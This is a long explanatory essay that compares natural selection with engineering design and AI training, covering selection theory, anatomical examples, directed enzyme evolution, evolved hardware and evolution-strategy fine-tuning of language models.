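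The choice of measure has a biological basis and isn't made just to get the right answer. If we counted every percentage point equally, the steepest way up would be to increase a fit type just as fast when it had no living members as when it had millions. No population can do that, because new members of a type have to come from existing ones.

Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, analyse selection on traits that vary continuously. They assume an infinite population without mutation or drift, in which each phenotype has a fixed fitness. If a trait follows a bell curve, selection changes its average at a rate equal to its variance times the slope of fitness. Suppose beak length has a variance of 4 square millimetres, and each extra millimetre adds 0.01 to the growth rate. Average beak length then rises by 0.04 millimetres per generation.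 If all the beaks were the same length, the average wouldn't rise, even if longer beaks would be useful.

Over longer periods, selection in this model approaches Newton's method, which uses the curvature of a hill as well as its slope to jump to the top. For a single trait, the distance the average has moved after t generations is

slope / (1/(tV) + C)

where V is the trait's initial variance and C is the curvature. If V is 1, the slope is 0.1 and C is 0.01, the peak is 10 units away. The average has moved 5 units after 100 generations and 9 after 900. The variance falls meanwhile to 0.5 and then to 0.1, so the population bunches together as it nears the top.

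A real population couldn't do this by selection alone. The peak in the example is 10 standard deviations from the starting average, and the most extreme individual in a population of a million is likely to be only about 4.9 away. By the hundredth generation, the formula puts the average beyond any individual in the starting population. Otwinowski and LaMont point out that the formula fails when strong selection leaves too few variants, and that only mutation and recombination can supply more. They built a search algorithm on these principles that adjusts the strength of selection to keep diversity constant. When they set the diversity too low, the search stopped before reaching the best solution.

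The replicator equation also leaves out luck. Otwinowski and LaMont note that in a standard model of a finite population, a new type with a 1 per cent advantage has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The population climbs the natural gradient on average, but most of the new types that would have moved it upward die out.

### Learning without getting anywhere

The same metric lets us calculate how fast a population is changing. *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* (Frank, 2009) shows that the square of this speed is the variance in fitness. Frank suggests that the unequal success of a population's members provides information about the environment, and that the population's genes capture part of it. In his 2012 article, he argues that biologists have had the explanation backwards, and that the variances in their equations matter because they measure information. For the two types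 with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.1, his measure gives about 0.003 bits in the first generation.

The result about speed needs fewer assumptions than steepest ascent does. It holds even if fitness depends on which other types are present, and this weakens its interpretation as a gain of information. Three types might beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, with every win adding as much to the winner's growth as it takes from the loser's. The average growth rate is then always zero, but the shares keep changing, because rock spreads when scissors are common, paper then spreads at the expense of rock, and so on. The variance in fitness is positive throughout, so by this measure the population is always acquiring information, even though it returns to the same shares after each cycle.

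Frank admitted in 2009 that the link with information might be "just an interesting analogy", though he suspected something deeper. He has since extended it. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts natural selection, Newton's method and Bayesian updating (revising probabilities in the light of evidence) into one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

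The formula Δθ = Mf + b + ξ describes the change in a system's parameters as a force f that pushes towards better performance, rescaled by a metric M, plus a bias b and random noise ξ. For natural selection, the metric corresponds to the variation in the population. The formula lets us compare methods by what each uses as its metric or its noise. But its four terms are flexible enough to fit many processes, so a good fit tells us little about how well a process works. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, fits if we count the falling payoffs as part of the bias.

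### When mutating and selecting follows the slope

In the replicator equation, selection acts on types that already exist. Another model starts with a single genome and shows how random mutation and selection can together increase fitness in small steps. This process more closely resembles gradient descent, the usual way of training AI models, which changes every parameter in the direction that locally reduces the model's error.

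Imagine a genome that is a list of numbers, with a score for every possible list. A parent produces one exact copy of itself and one with a small random mutation m, and only one of the two survives. The mutant is more likely to survive if its score is higher. For very small mutations, its chance is about

½ + k(g · m)

where g is the list of slopes, one for each number in the genome, and k measures the strength of selection. The product g · m is how much the mutation changes the score.

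To find the average step, we multiply each mutation by its chance of surviving and average the results. The ½ in that chance adds nothing to the average, because every mutation is as likely as its opposite and the two cancel. The average step is therefore kσ²g, where σ² is the variance of the mutations in each number. It points straight up the slope, without anyone having to calculate the slope. If the score rises three times as steeply with one number as with another, the first will on average change three times as much.

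The result depends on strong assumptions. The score must never change, the genome must consist of continuous numbers and have a fixed length, and mutations must be tiny and equally likely in all directions. There must also be only one parent at a time and no recombination. We can allow a larger population with several mutations spreading at once if recombination eventually mixes all the genes, but that rules out splitting into separate species. Real genomes consist of discrete letters and change in length. Fitness also often depends on which other organisms are present, as it does for the defectors and the trees, so the score is not fixed.

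Even within the model, it would be too strong to call mutation and selection equivalent to gradient descent, because the random errors in the two processes have different patterns. Stochastic gradient descent, the version used to train AI models, estimates the slopes from a random batch of training examples. Suppose that every example pushes two parameters up together or down together, but that these pushes cancel out over the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent will move the two parameters together, in whichever direction the latest batch pushes them. In the model of mutation and selection, the two numbers will wander independently, although their average step is zero in both processes.

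Mutations of realistic size also behave differently from gradient steps. A large mutation can carry a genome across a dip to higher ground on the other side, and selection will then favour it because its score is higher. A gradient step, however long, depends only on the slope at its starting point.

It also isn't surprising that the average step follows the gradient. The mutations in the model favour no direction, so only the slopes could give the steps one. Almost any blind search by small changes would also follow the gradient on average. The model does show that trial and error systematically tends uphill when the score stays fixed, which is a stronger claim than that both processes are local and random. But it doesn't show that the two are equally fast or tend to find the same solutions, and it doesn't settle what evolution can tell us about the goals of trained AI.

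### What counts as an optimiser

On a loose definition, an optimiser is any process that moves a system towards states that rank higher on some measure. Natural selection qualifies, but so does almost every other process, because we can choose the measure after seeing what the process does. For example, selection in the prisoner's dilemma population is a poor optimiser if we measure the number of offspring, but a very good one if we measure the number of defectors. AI researchers have proposed several more demanding definitions.

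In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested measuring "optimisation power" in bits. We rank all possible outcomes, find the fraction that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and count how many times we must halve the full set to reach that fraction. Suppose selection has produced a genome with 70 good sites out of 100. Only about one in 25,000 random genomes would have that many, so the optimisation power is 14.6 bits.

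Yudkowsky counts evolution as an optimisation process, and his measure of optimisation power works well when outcomes have an obvious ranking. For a person, we might work out the ranking from what she wants, but natural selection wants nothing, so we have to supply one. If we rank mixtures of cooperators and defectors by average fitness, every mixture is at least as good as the final population, so the optimisation power is zero. If we rank them by the share of defectors, the same population gets the highest possible score.

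Alex Flint, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a definition in 2020 that doesn't need a ranking. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and continues to do so if something disturbs it along the way, as a marble in a bowl does. This is close to what it means for a system to be steered, and to the persistence and plasticity that philosophers look for in goal-directed behaviour.

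The peppered moths also qualify under Flint's definition, if we take the system to be the moths, the birds and the clean trees together. Lenski's bacteria qualify too, since all twelve populations came to multiply faster, but using citrate was not a target in this sense because only one population evolved the ability. The prisoner's dilemma population qualifies, with universal defection as its target. The rock-paper-scissors population doesn't, because it never settles and a disturbance moves it to a different cycle. The definition thus separates optimising from improving, which seems right for natural selection.

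Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, distinguished between selection and control in 2019. A selection process in his sense can try many options, evaluate each and keep the best, as a computer does when it searches for the shortest route. A controller, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, has to act as events unfold and can't take an action back. Natural selection is mostly a selection process, because a population tests many variants at once and the better ones multiply. But its tests are real events, so a species that goes extinct during the search can't try again the way a computer can return to an earlier route. Lenski can restart his populations from the freezer, and in that respect his experiment is a better search than evolution in the wild.

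The online essay *Optimisation* instead divides the subject by whether predictions guide the behaviour. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic are on the selective side, and a hacker looking for a way into a secure system is on the predictive side. Dog breeders are a mixture, since they predict which parents will give good puppies but still depend on selection. The essay warns that it is easy to see intentions in the products of selection, as in the watchmaker argument for God. In discussing evolution and similar processes, *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* similarly contrasts scoring actions by their actual consequences with modelling the consequences in advance. An engineer can reject a weak bridge on paper because she can predict that it would fall.

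*Optimisation* classes gradient descent as selective, and its readers disagreed about this. One objected that gradient descent has no population of candidates, and that nothing in it competes or gets rejected. Another replied that all the possible small steps could be seen as the candidates, with the local slope determining which one is taken. But on that view the rejected steps never exist, whereas natural selection can reject only organisms that have already been born.

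## Comparing what selection and design produce in bodies, proteins and circuits

Engineers can shut a machine down to rebuild a part, but every ancestor of a living animal had to survive and breed with the body it had. The products of design and natural selection should therefore differ in ways we can look for. Anatomy allows one comparison, and enzymes and electronic devices allow closer ones because people have applied both selection and design to them.

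### A nerve that takes the long way round

The larynx, or voice box, is close to the brain. Yet the recurrent laryngeal nerves, one on each side, run past it into the chest, loop under a large artery and run back up the neck. In a giraffe with a neck of 2.4 metres, this route is nearly 5 metres long.

Fish anatomy explains the nerve's route. In a fish, branches of the vagus nerve pass behind the gill arteries to reach the gills. This path is short because a fish has no neck. Mammal embryos still form a series of arches with nerves and arteries in much the same arrangement, and parts of these arches become the larynx and the great vessels near the heart. As our ancestors evolved necks, the heart and its vessels ended up further from the head. The nerves were already hooked behind the vessels, so they grew longer.

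Each small extension of the nerve harmed the animal very little. A shorter route would have required the nerve to pass on the other side of an artery in the embryo, and there is no halfway position from which selection could have started.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve could take a direct route to the larynx, at least on the right side, because in some people it does. *A Computed Tomography Study on the Prevalence of Lusorian Artery* explains that this happens when one of the embryo's arch arteries on that side fails to develop normally. The artery to the right arm then grows from a different part of the aorta, and the nerve, with no artery to loop under, runs directly to the larynx. The unusual nerve causes no symptoms, though it can mislead a surgeon operating on the thyroid. But the direct route comes with a misplaced artery, and the left nerve still loops under the aorta.

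The nerve's detour was probably much longer in sauropod dinosaurs. Taylor and Wedel (2013), in *Why sauropods had long necks; and why giraffes have short necks*, put the longest sauropod necks at 15 metres, six times the record for a giraffe. All living four-limbed vertebrates have the looping nerve, so sauropods presumably did too, and theirs would have been about 30 metres long. At 50 metres per second, a signal would have taken more than half a second to travel along it.

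Neck bones show a similar inheritance. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* points out that nearly all mammals have seven neck vertebrae, including the giraffe and the narwhal, which has almost no neck. Giraffes evolved longer vertebrae instead of more of them. Sauropods had both longer vertebrae and more of them, so seven is the number mammals inherited rather than the best number for necks in general.

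The nerve supplies the windpipe and the gullet on its way to the larynx, and some people defend its route for that reason. This explains the path of some fibres, but the ones that end at the larynx could travel separately, as another branch of the vagus already reaches the larynx without the detour. The nerve is therefore good evidence that nobody designed the giraffe from scratch. It is weaker evidence against a guide like the one Gray proposed, who works through small variations and would have had to start from the same inherited layout.

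### The backward retina

People often cite the vertebrate eye as a worse blunder. Its light-sensitive cells are at the back of the retina and point away from the light. *Biophysical Properties of Optogenetic Tools and Their Application for Vision Restoration Approaches* notes that light has to pass through all the other retinal tissue to reach these cells, except at the fovea, the small pit we use for sharp vision. The nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole, which gives each eye a blind spot. The octopus eye looks much like ours, but its light-sensitive cells point towards the light and it has no blind spot. Yudkowsky writes in *Thou Art Godshatter* that a human engineer wouldn't have built the retina backward.

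It is less clear that the arrangement does much harm. The tissue in front is nearly transparent, and some of it may even help by guiding light. Müller cells, which support the retina's nerve cells, run through most of its thickness. *Epiretinal membrane* compares them to optical fibres and reports that the fovea has roughly one for each cone, the type of cell that detects colour. *The anatomy of the foveola reinvestigated* describes Müller cells with the same optical properties at the centre of the fovea in monkeys. A 2026 review, *In vivo cellular-resolution imaging of retina*, says only that they "may" guide light, and few researchers have studied them in living eyes.

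The backward position of the light-sensitive cells in the vertebrate eye also puts them next to the pigmented layer that renews them and the blood vessels that feed them. An engineer might accept a small blind spot in exchange, particularly in an animal whose two eyes cover each other's blind spots. Eagles have backward retinas, and no octopus, whose retina faces forward, is known to see as sharply.

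Mice have a different adaptation to the same problem. In most cells, the densest DNA lies around the edge of the nucleus, but in the rod cells that mice use to see at night, it lies in the middle. *Rod nuclear architecture determines contrast transmission of the retina* found that this arrangement reduces the light scattered at wide angles, so mice can detect fainter contrasts. Light has to cross the nuclei to reach the part of the rod that detects it. If the rods faced the other way, their nuclei would be behind that part and couldn't blur the image. So later changes do seem to have had to work around an inherited layout, but the resulting eyes are very good.

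### Jacob's tinkerer

The French biologist François Jacob gave this kind of history its usual name, tinkering. In *Evolution and Tinkering*, Jacob (1977) compared natural selection to someone who makes a radio cabinet out of a broken chair. An engineer has a plan, with materials and tools prepared for the job, while a tinkerer makes something that works out of string, wood and old cardboard.

One of his examples is the lung, in an account taken from Ernst Mayr. Some freshwater fish living in stagnant, oxygen-poor pools began swallowing air and absorbing oxygen through the wall of the gullet. Fish with a larger gullet surface did better. Pouches formed in the wall and, over many generations, enlarged into lungs. At every stage the fish had a working gullet and got some extra oxygen, so they benefited even before the lung was fully formed.

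Jacob found the same reuse in molecules. For example, the spare copy of a duplicated gene occasionally acquires a new function. He also thought that vertebrates as different as a hen and a whale have much the same chemistry and differ mainly in when and where they use their genes.

Jacob went too far when he put the chance that a working protein would arise from a random string of amino acids at practically zero. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion random proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for any that would stick to ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They estimated that about one in 100 billion could. Such proteins are rare, and sticking to a molecule is a modest achievement for a protein, but a large enough search can find one. Biologists have since found genes that arose from DNA that previously coded for no protein.

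Jacob's comparison of evolution to tinkering combines the claim that evolution reuses existing parts with the less well supported claim that this makes the results imperfect. According to *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution*, Darwin had already used the idea of tinkering to describe how evolution proceeds, and Jacob linked it to the imperfections of the result. Reuse is everywhere in biology, but whether it makes a particular organ worse has to be settled case by case, as the retina shows. Jacob's evidence of imperfection includes an estimate that half of all human conceptions end in miscarriage, often because the embryo has the wrong number of chromosomes. He also compared the human brain, with its newer outer layers on top of older structures that handle emotion, to a horse cart with a jet engine. The miscarriages are better evidence, because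 the brain example relies on a theory of separate emotional and intellectual layers that most neuroscientists have since abandoned.

Reuse can produce a very good organ if each stage is useful. *Darwin's Greatest Discovery* describes a range of eyes in living molluscs. A limpet has a few pigmented cells connected to nerve fibres. In slit-shell molluscs these cells sit in a cup, which gives some sense of where light comes from, and in the nautilus the cup has nearly closed, leaving a pinhole. The marine snail *Murex* has a simple lens, and the octopus has an eye as complex as ours. None of these animals is the ancestor of another, but they show that an eye can be useful at every stage.

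### What an engineer can skip

In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky writes that human designers, unlike natural selection, can design one part in anticipation of another they haven't designed yet and can change several interdependent parts at once.

Those abilities matter most when the route to a better design passes through a worse one. An engineer replacing a car's petrol engine with an electric motor can leave the car with neither for a while, because nobody has to drive it during the work. To turn the retina round gradually, a lineage of fish might have had to find food for many generations with eyes whose cells were badly connected.

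Parts that depend on each other are hard to evolve even when the intermediate stage does no harm. In Yudkowsky's example, allele B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to individuals that also have allele A. While 1 per cent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 per cent. A rule of thumb for small advantages is that a new mutation's chance of spreading is about twice its advantage, so B has one chance in a thousand. Once everyone has A, the chance is one in ten. Yudkowsky concluded that complex adaptations have to evolve one step at a time, each taking perhaps a thousand generations, while a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

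The delay is shorter than that suggests, because B can start to spread before A reaches everyone. When half the population has A, B already has one chance in twenty. Yudkowsky accepted this when a reader of the original post asked what it means for a gene to have spread. Selection also sometimes crosses a dip, through a large mutation or by chance in a small population. But the programmer's advantage is enormous even if the delay is a tenth of what Yudkowsky supposed.

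Engineers can also copy from unrelated designs. If snakes evolve a better venom, foxes get no benefit from it. *An Alien God* attributes this to each breeding population evolving separately, with nothing to direct them all. In a story Paley tells, telescope makers had trouble with coloured fringes around the image until one of them asked how the eye avoids the same problem. He concluded that it combines substances that bend light differently, and copied the idea in glass. We now know that the human eye isn't corrected for colour in this way, so the solution worked in telescopes even though it came from a mistake about the eye.

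Copying does occur in nature. A reader commenting on the original blog post of Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out that genes can move between species, though this matters little in mammals. It is very important in bacteria, where antibiotic resistance often spreads this way. Mitochondria, which release energy in our cells, descend from bacteria that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. In these cases a whole working gene or organism moved. But a fox with a snake's venom gene would still lack the fangs and glands, and it might poison itself.

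### Three rounds with an enzyme

Enzymes allow a fairer comparison, because chemists can apply both selection and design to the same task. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for directed evolution, which is artificial selection applied to molecules. *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments* (Chen and Arnold, 1993) describes an early campaign using subtilisin E, a bacterial enzyme that cuts up other proteins. The enzyme works well in water but poorly in dimethylformamide, an industrial solvent.

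The researchers deliberately copied the enzyme's gene inaccurately, so that the copies contained random mutations, and put the copies into bacteria, which made the variant enzymes. They then tested how well the variants broke down a milk protein in the presence of the solvent. They used the best variant as the parent of the next round.

Arnold's group began with a variant that already had four helpful mutations, and three rounds added six more. The final enzyme was 256 times as efficient as the natural one in 60 per cent dimethylformamide. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the work involved thousands of variants, and nobody could have predicted the combined benefit of the ten mutations.

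Subtilisin E has 275 amino acids, and there are more than 10³⁰ ways to change ten of them, so the thousands of variants screened were a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Stepwise selection didn't have to search them all because it kept the gains from each round and tested only variants close to the current best. Seven of the ten changes also occur in natural subtilisins from other species, so the campaign found some changes that had already evolved in nature, without using those sequences as a guide.

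Directed evolution needs some initial activity to improve. *Biocatalytic asymmetric synthesis of chiral amines from ketones applied to sitagliptin manufacture* (Savile et al., 2010) describes how researchers developed an enzyme to make a diabetes drug. The closest natural enzyme catalyzed the right kind of reaction but had no activity on the compound they needed. Every random variant would also have been inactive, so selection would have had no differences to act on. The researchers used a computer model to see where the compound would collide with the enzyme, and enlarged that part of the pocket. The new enzyme was barely active, but directed evolution could then turn it into one suitable for a factory.

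### Designing a catalyst from scratch

The Kemp elimination, a chemical reaction, is a standard test of enzyme design because no natural enzyme is known to have evolved for it. Designers work out by computer which amino acids should surround the reacting molecule, then find a protein that can hold them in place.

The early results were poor. Röthlisberger and colleagues (2008), in *Kemp elimination catalysts by computational enzyme design*, tested 59 designs, of which 8 worked. Directed evolution then improved one of them more than 200-fold, to a catalytic efficiency of 2,600. (The unit is per molar per second, and the figure measures how fast an enzyme works when the molecule it acts on is scarce.)

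Another group's first design, HG-1, didn't work. In *Iterative approach to computational enzyme design* (2012), Privett and colleagues examined its crystal structure, simulated its movements, and found that water was getting into the active site and that the amino acids there were too flexible. They moved the site deeper into the protein, and the next version worked. After one more change, a different team put the enzyme through 17 rounds of directed evolution and reached an efficiency of 230,000, with about 700 reactions per second.

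Listov and colleagues (2025), in *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, tried to skip the evolutionary rounds. They assembled new proteins on the computer from fragments of natural ones. Only a handful of the first 70 or so designs catalysed the reaction measurably. They then refined the active sites by computation, without screening random mutants. The best enzyme differed from every natural protein by more than 140 amino acids and had an efficiency of 12,700. Redesigning an amino acid that all earlier designs had treated as essential raised the efficiency above 100,000, and the enzyme catalysed 30 reactions per second.

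On this reaction, the evolved enzyme is still about twice as efficient as the designed one and does more than twenty times as many reactions per second. But it began as a design and took 17 rounds of laboratory work. Design has narrowed the gap quickly, although one easy test reaction can't show how it would do on the harder reactions that industry needs.

Other chemists combine the two methods. *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Arnold's laboratory, reports work on five positions in an enzyme's active site whose effects depend on one another. In such cases the benefits of the best single changes don't add up, so ordinary directed evolution tends to get stuck. Five positions with 20 possible amino acids each give 3.2 million combinations. The researchers tested a first batch and used the results to train a statistical model, which predicted the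 yield of every untested combination and the uncertainty of each prediction. They chose the next batch both for high predicted yields and to reduce the uncertainty, then tested it and retrained the model. After three rounds and a few hundred tests, the yield of the desired product rose from 12 to 93 per cent.

A model of this kind gives the search limited foresight. It can send the search straight to a combination of several changes without testing the intermediate enzymes, some of which may be worse than the starting one. It can do this without representing why the combination works.

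### Circuits nobody drew

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used selection to configure a computer chip made of simple cells whose functions and connections could be reprogrammed. His paper *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) reports evolving a circuit to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. Thompson limited the circuit to a corner of 100 cells and gave it no clock, the steady pulse that designers use to keep a circuit's parts in step.

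He started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a circuit. He loaded each circuit onto the real chip, played it the tones and scored its output. Strings that scored better left more copies, which mutation and recombination altered. After about 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests, a circuit distinguished the tones perfectly. It had no obvious means of keeping time, and its parts switched in billionths of a second, while one cycle of each tone lasted a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of a second.

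Most of the 100 cells were unnecessary. But the circuit worked less well when Thompson held certain cells at a fixed value, including a few with no wired path to the output. Those few may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through stray electrical effects that a designer would have tried to exclude. The same circuit performed worse when he loaded it onto another part of the chip. It also became unreliable outside the temperature range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved. Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later worked out much, but not all, of how it operated.

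The circuit relied on incidental properties of one chip in one room, because every test used that chip in that room. An engineer would have designed the circuit to work on all chips of that type, using more cells.

Evolving hardware doesn't always work so well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalled a fellow student who tried to evolve computations on a similar chip and took half a semester to get seven input signals to come out of seven outputs in the right order.

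*Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hornby and colleagues, 2006) describes antennas evolved for three small NASA satellites launched that year. The program varied the lengths and angles of bent wires and scored each shape in a simulator. The winner looked like a mangled paper clip, and its design is hard to explain. A pair of evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for a conventional pair. When the planned orbit changed and the first evolved design no longer suited it, the team had a replacement within about a month.

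Nobody could look at the antenna and give a purpose for each bend, as Paley could for each part of a watch. The standard equations for radio waves still predict how it behaves, which is why it could be selected in a simulator. Thompson's circuit was harder to explain because it relied on effects that no standard model of the chip included.

### Is design also trial and error?

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought the contrast between selection and design had been exaggerated. In *Blind variation and selective retention in creative thought as in other knowledge processes* (1960), he argued that anyone who goes beyond what is already known has to guess. By "blind" he meant that being right does not make a guess more likely to occur. Biologists mean the same thing when they deny that variation is directed. A designer can often avoid guessing by using a theory or a rule, but Campbell held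 that people acquired those shortcuts through earlier guesses, most of which failed.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who turned to history, found the same process in aircraft design. In the early 1930s, retractable wheels were not an obvious improvement, because they added weight and complexity, and John Northrop built fast, successful aircraft with fixed wheels inside streamlined covers. Designers tried both and settled on retraction as speeds rose. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Vincenti argues more generally that engineering knowledge grows by variation and selection, and that much of the selection happens in calculations and wind tunnels before anyone builds the aircraft.

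Campbell and Vincenti are right that design involves trial and error, but this doesn't make it equivalent to natural selection. Listov's enzymes give a rough idea of how much testing foresight can save. Picking the best of 70 designs provides about 6 bits of information. Specifying 140 amino acids exactly, each from 20 possibilities, takes about 600 bits. Many other sequences would no doubt have worked as well, so the real requirement is lower, but laboratory tests can't have supplied more than a small part of it. The rest came from the calculations and from the natural proteins that provided the fragments.

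Those proteins are themselves products of billions of years of trial and error, as Campbell could point out, so part of the saving comes from organisms that died long ago. But natural selection can't use its past as designers can. A lineage inherits what succeeded in its own ancestors but, apart from the occasional transferred gene, not what succeeded in other lineages, and it keeps no record of why anything failed. A bacterium with a useless enzyme simply leaves fewer descendants, whereas Privett's group found out why HG-1 had failed and corrected the next design.

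Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that blind trials can be the better choice when each one takes few resources or when nobody understands the system well enough to make predictions. Arnold chose random mutation for subtilisin because in 1993 she could not have used any theory to predict which ten amino acids to change.

The processes also differ in what is lost when a variant fails. In the wild, a failed variant is an organism that may be able to suffer. In directed evolution, it is usually an enzyme in a dish of bacteria, and the chemist discards most of the successful variants as well. NASA's rejected antennas were descriptions in a computer. Designers also dismiss some ideas before writing them down, which takes the least time and material.

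Some design failures still kill people. The De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Other manufacturers could learn from the result without losing their own aircraft. De Havilland had tested the cabin for fatigue before the crashes, but on a section that its engineers had already exposed to much higher pressure. That had strengthened the metal around the places where cracks would start, so the test section lasted far longer than the aircraft that carried passengers.

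## Computing experiments: evolutionary search and gradient training of AI

Engineers have used evolutionary search to design circuits and antennas, but they train nearly all large AI models by gradient descent, which needs no population of competing variants. A language model, the kind of AI that writes text and computer programs, is in effect a long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error, whereas selection uses only each variant's overall performance. But since 2025 several groups have trained language models by a form of selection, sometimes with better results than gradient descent.

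### A billion slopes for the price of three runs

The obvious way to find the slopes, called finite differences, is to nudge each parameter in turn, rerun the model and measure how much the error changes. For a model with a billion parameters, finding every slope once takes a billion and one runs. At a hundredth of a second per run, that is 116 days, and training can involve many thousands of steps.

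Backpropagation finds the same slopes by working backwards through the calculation. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a, then multiplies the result by b. The input is 2, a is 3 and b is 1, so the output is 6. The right answer is 10, and the error is the square of the difference, or 16. The error changes 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 times as fast as the output. The output rises 6 times as fast as b, so the slope for b is −8 × 6 = −48. It rises twice as fast as a, so the slope for a is −8 × 2 = −16. Backpropagation calculates the −8 once and uses it for both slopes.

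A large network shares far more of the work in this way. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model forwards, so computing all billion slopes takes about as much arithmetic as running it forwards three times.

The simplest kind of selection yields much less information from each run. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original evolution strategy of 1965, which compared one parent with one mutated offspring and kept the better. In a model with a billion parameters, only about one part in 31,600 of a typical random change lies along the steepest direction, and the rest is irrelevant or harmful.

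But backpropagation has to store intermediate results, which takes memory, and it works only if the calculation has usable slopes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evolution strategy needs only a score, so it can train models whose parameters are whole numbers, or systems that include ordinary software.

### How an evolution strategy works

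Modern evolution strategies combine many variants instead of picking a winner. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the following procedure for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add a small random number to every parameter of each copy.
2. Give all the copies the same questions and score their answers.
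3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its adjusted score, average the results over the 30 copies, and scale them by a chosen step size.
5. Add the result to the original model, discard the copies and start again.

If three copies scored 40, 50 and 60, their adjusted scores would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The parent would move towards the best copy and away from the worst, with both contributing equally to the move. On average the parent moves roughly up the gradient, as a population does in the simplest models of selection.

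In 2017 the method needed far more computing power. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, ran it on hundreds to thousands of parallel processors and trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes. Qiu and colleagues later reported that the 2017 team tested 10,000 variants per step, but Sarkar and colleagues gave a maximum of 1,440. The 2017 networks were tiny by today's standards, so many researchers were surprised that 30 variants per step were enough for models with billions of parameters.

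### Why thirty copies can be enough

Dailey and colleagues split each step into a useful part, along the gradient, and a useless part at right angles to it. Adding more copies leaves the useful part the same size on average but shrinks the useless part, because its random contributions increasingly cancel. With d parameters and N copies, the useless part is about √(d/N) times as large as the useful one. For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, it is still about 15,000 times as large.

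Such a step can still improve the model if most directions make little difference to the score. In a simplified form of their equation, the expected gain from one step is

gain ≈ αG − α²T/(2N)

Here α is the step size, G is the steepness of the gradient, and T is the total curvature, which measures how quickly the score falls off as the model moves in random directions. Suppose αG is 1 and α²T/2 is 6. Two copies give an expected loss of 2, and 6 copies break even. Thirty copies give an expected gain of 0.8, and 300 give 0.98, so the last 270 add only 0.18. T is small when only a few directions curve sharply. *Neural Thickets* (2026), by Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola, cites evidence that a few directions account for most of the improvement in fine-tuning. It also cites a study in which a model learned mathematical reasoning through changes to only 13 parameters.

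Dailey and colleagues measured the gain from single steps on small Sudoku puzzles. The gain rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 30, as the equation predicts.

They also found that for most of the training, all 30 copies did worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the parent solves 80 per cent of the puzzles and random damage lowers every copy's score by about 10 points. The useful or harmful part of each copy's change typically adds or subtracts half a point, so most copies score between 69 and 71. All score well below the parent, but the changes that produced a 71 still tend to point in better directions than those that produced a 69. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, the combined step is only about an eleventh as long as the changes made to each copy. Damage grows with the square of the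 distance, so it lowers the parent's score by only about 0.08 points, while the useful part of the step raises it by about 0.25.

With smaller random changes, some copies beat the parent, but training was much slower because noise hid the differences between the copies. Moving a short distance towards the best of the 30 copies worked, but less well than combining them all. The same thing happened in a 60,000-parameter network that learned to read handwritten digits, with 16 copies per step.

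Dailey and colleagues' description of this as a paradigm shift in optimisation seems too strong, because in their own equations the average step still points along the gradient. The method does differ from natural selection, though, because the computer can apply the changes in a low-scoring copy in reverse. If every mutant is worse than its parents, natural selection can only preserve the existing type. Recombination can bring together good alleles from different parents, but it can't apply a harmful mutation in reverse.

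*Hyper-ES* (2026) is more pessimistic about the method. It proves that random changes to a huge number of parameters are almost at right angles to the useful direction, and concludes that using an evolution strategy directly on large language models is "ineffective and unstable". Dailey and colleagues agree about the geometry, as their ratio of 15,000 to 1 shows, but the conclusion follows only if moving at right angles does harm, and it did very little harm in their experiments. *Hyper-ES* avoids the problem by searching only among combinations of directions that gradient descent has already found.

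The number of copies needed isn't always thirty. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of three sizes of model on school mathematics problems. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, eventually got worse with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. In the two larger models, 16 copies did nearly as well as 64, so the number of copies needed doesn't simply rise with the number of parameters.

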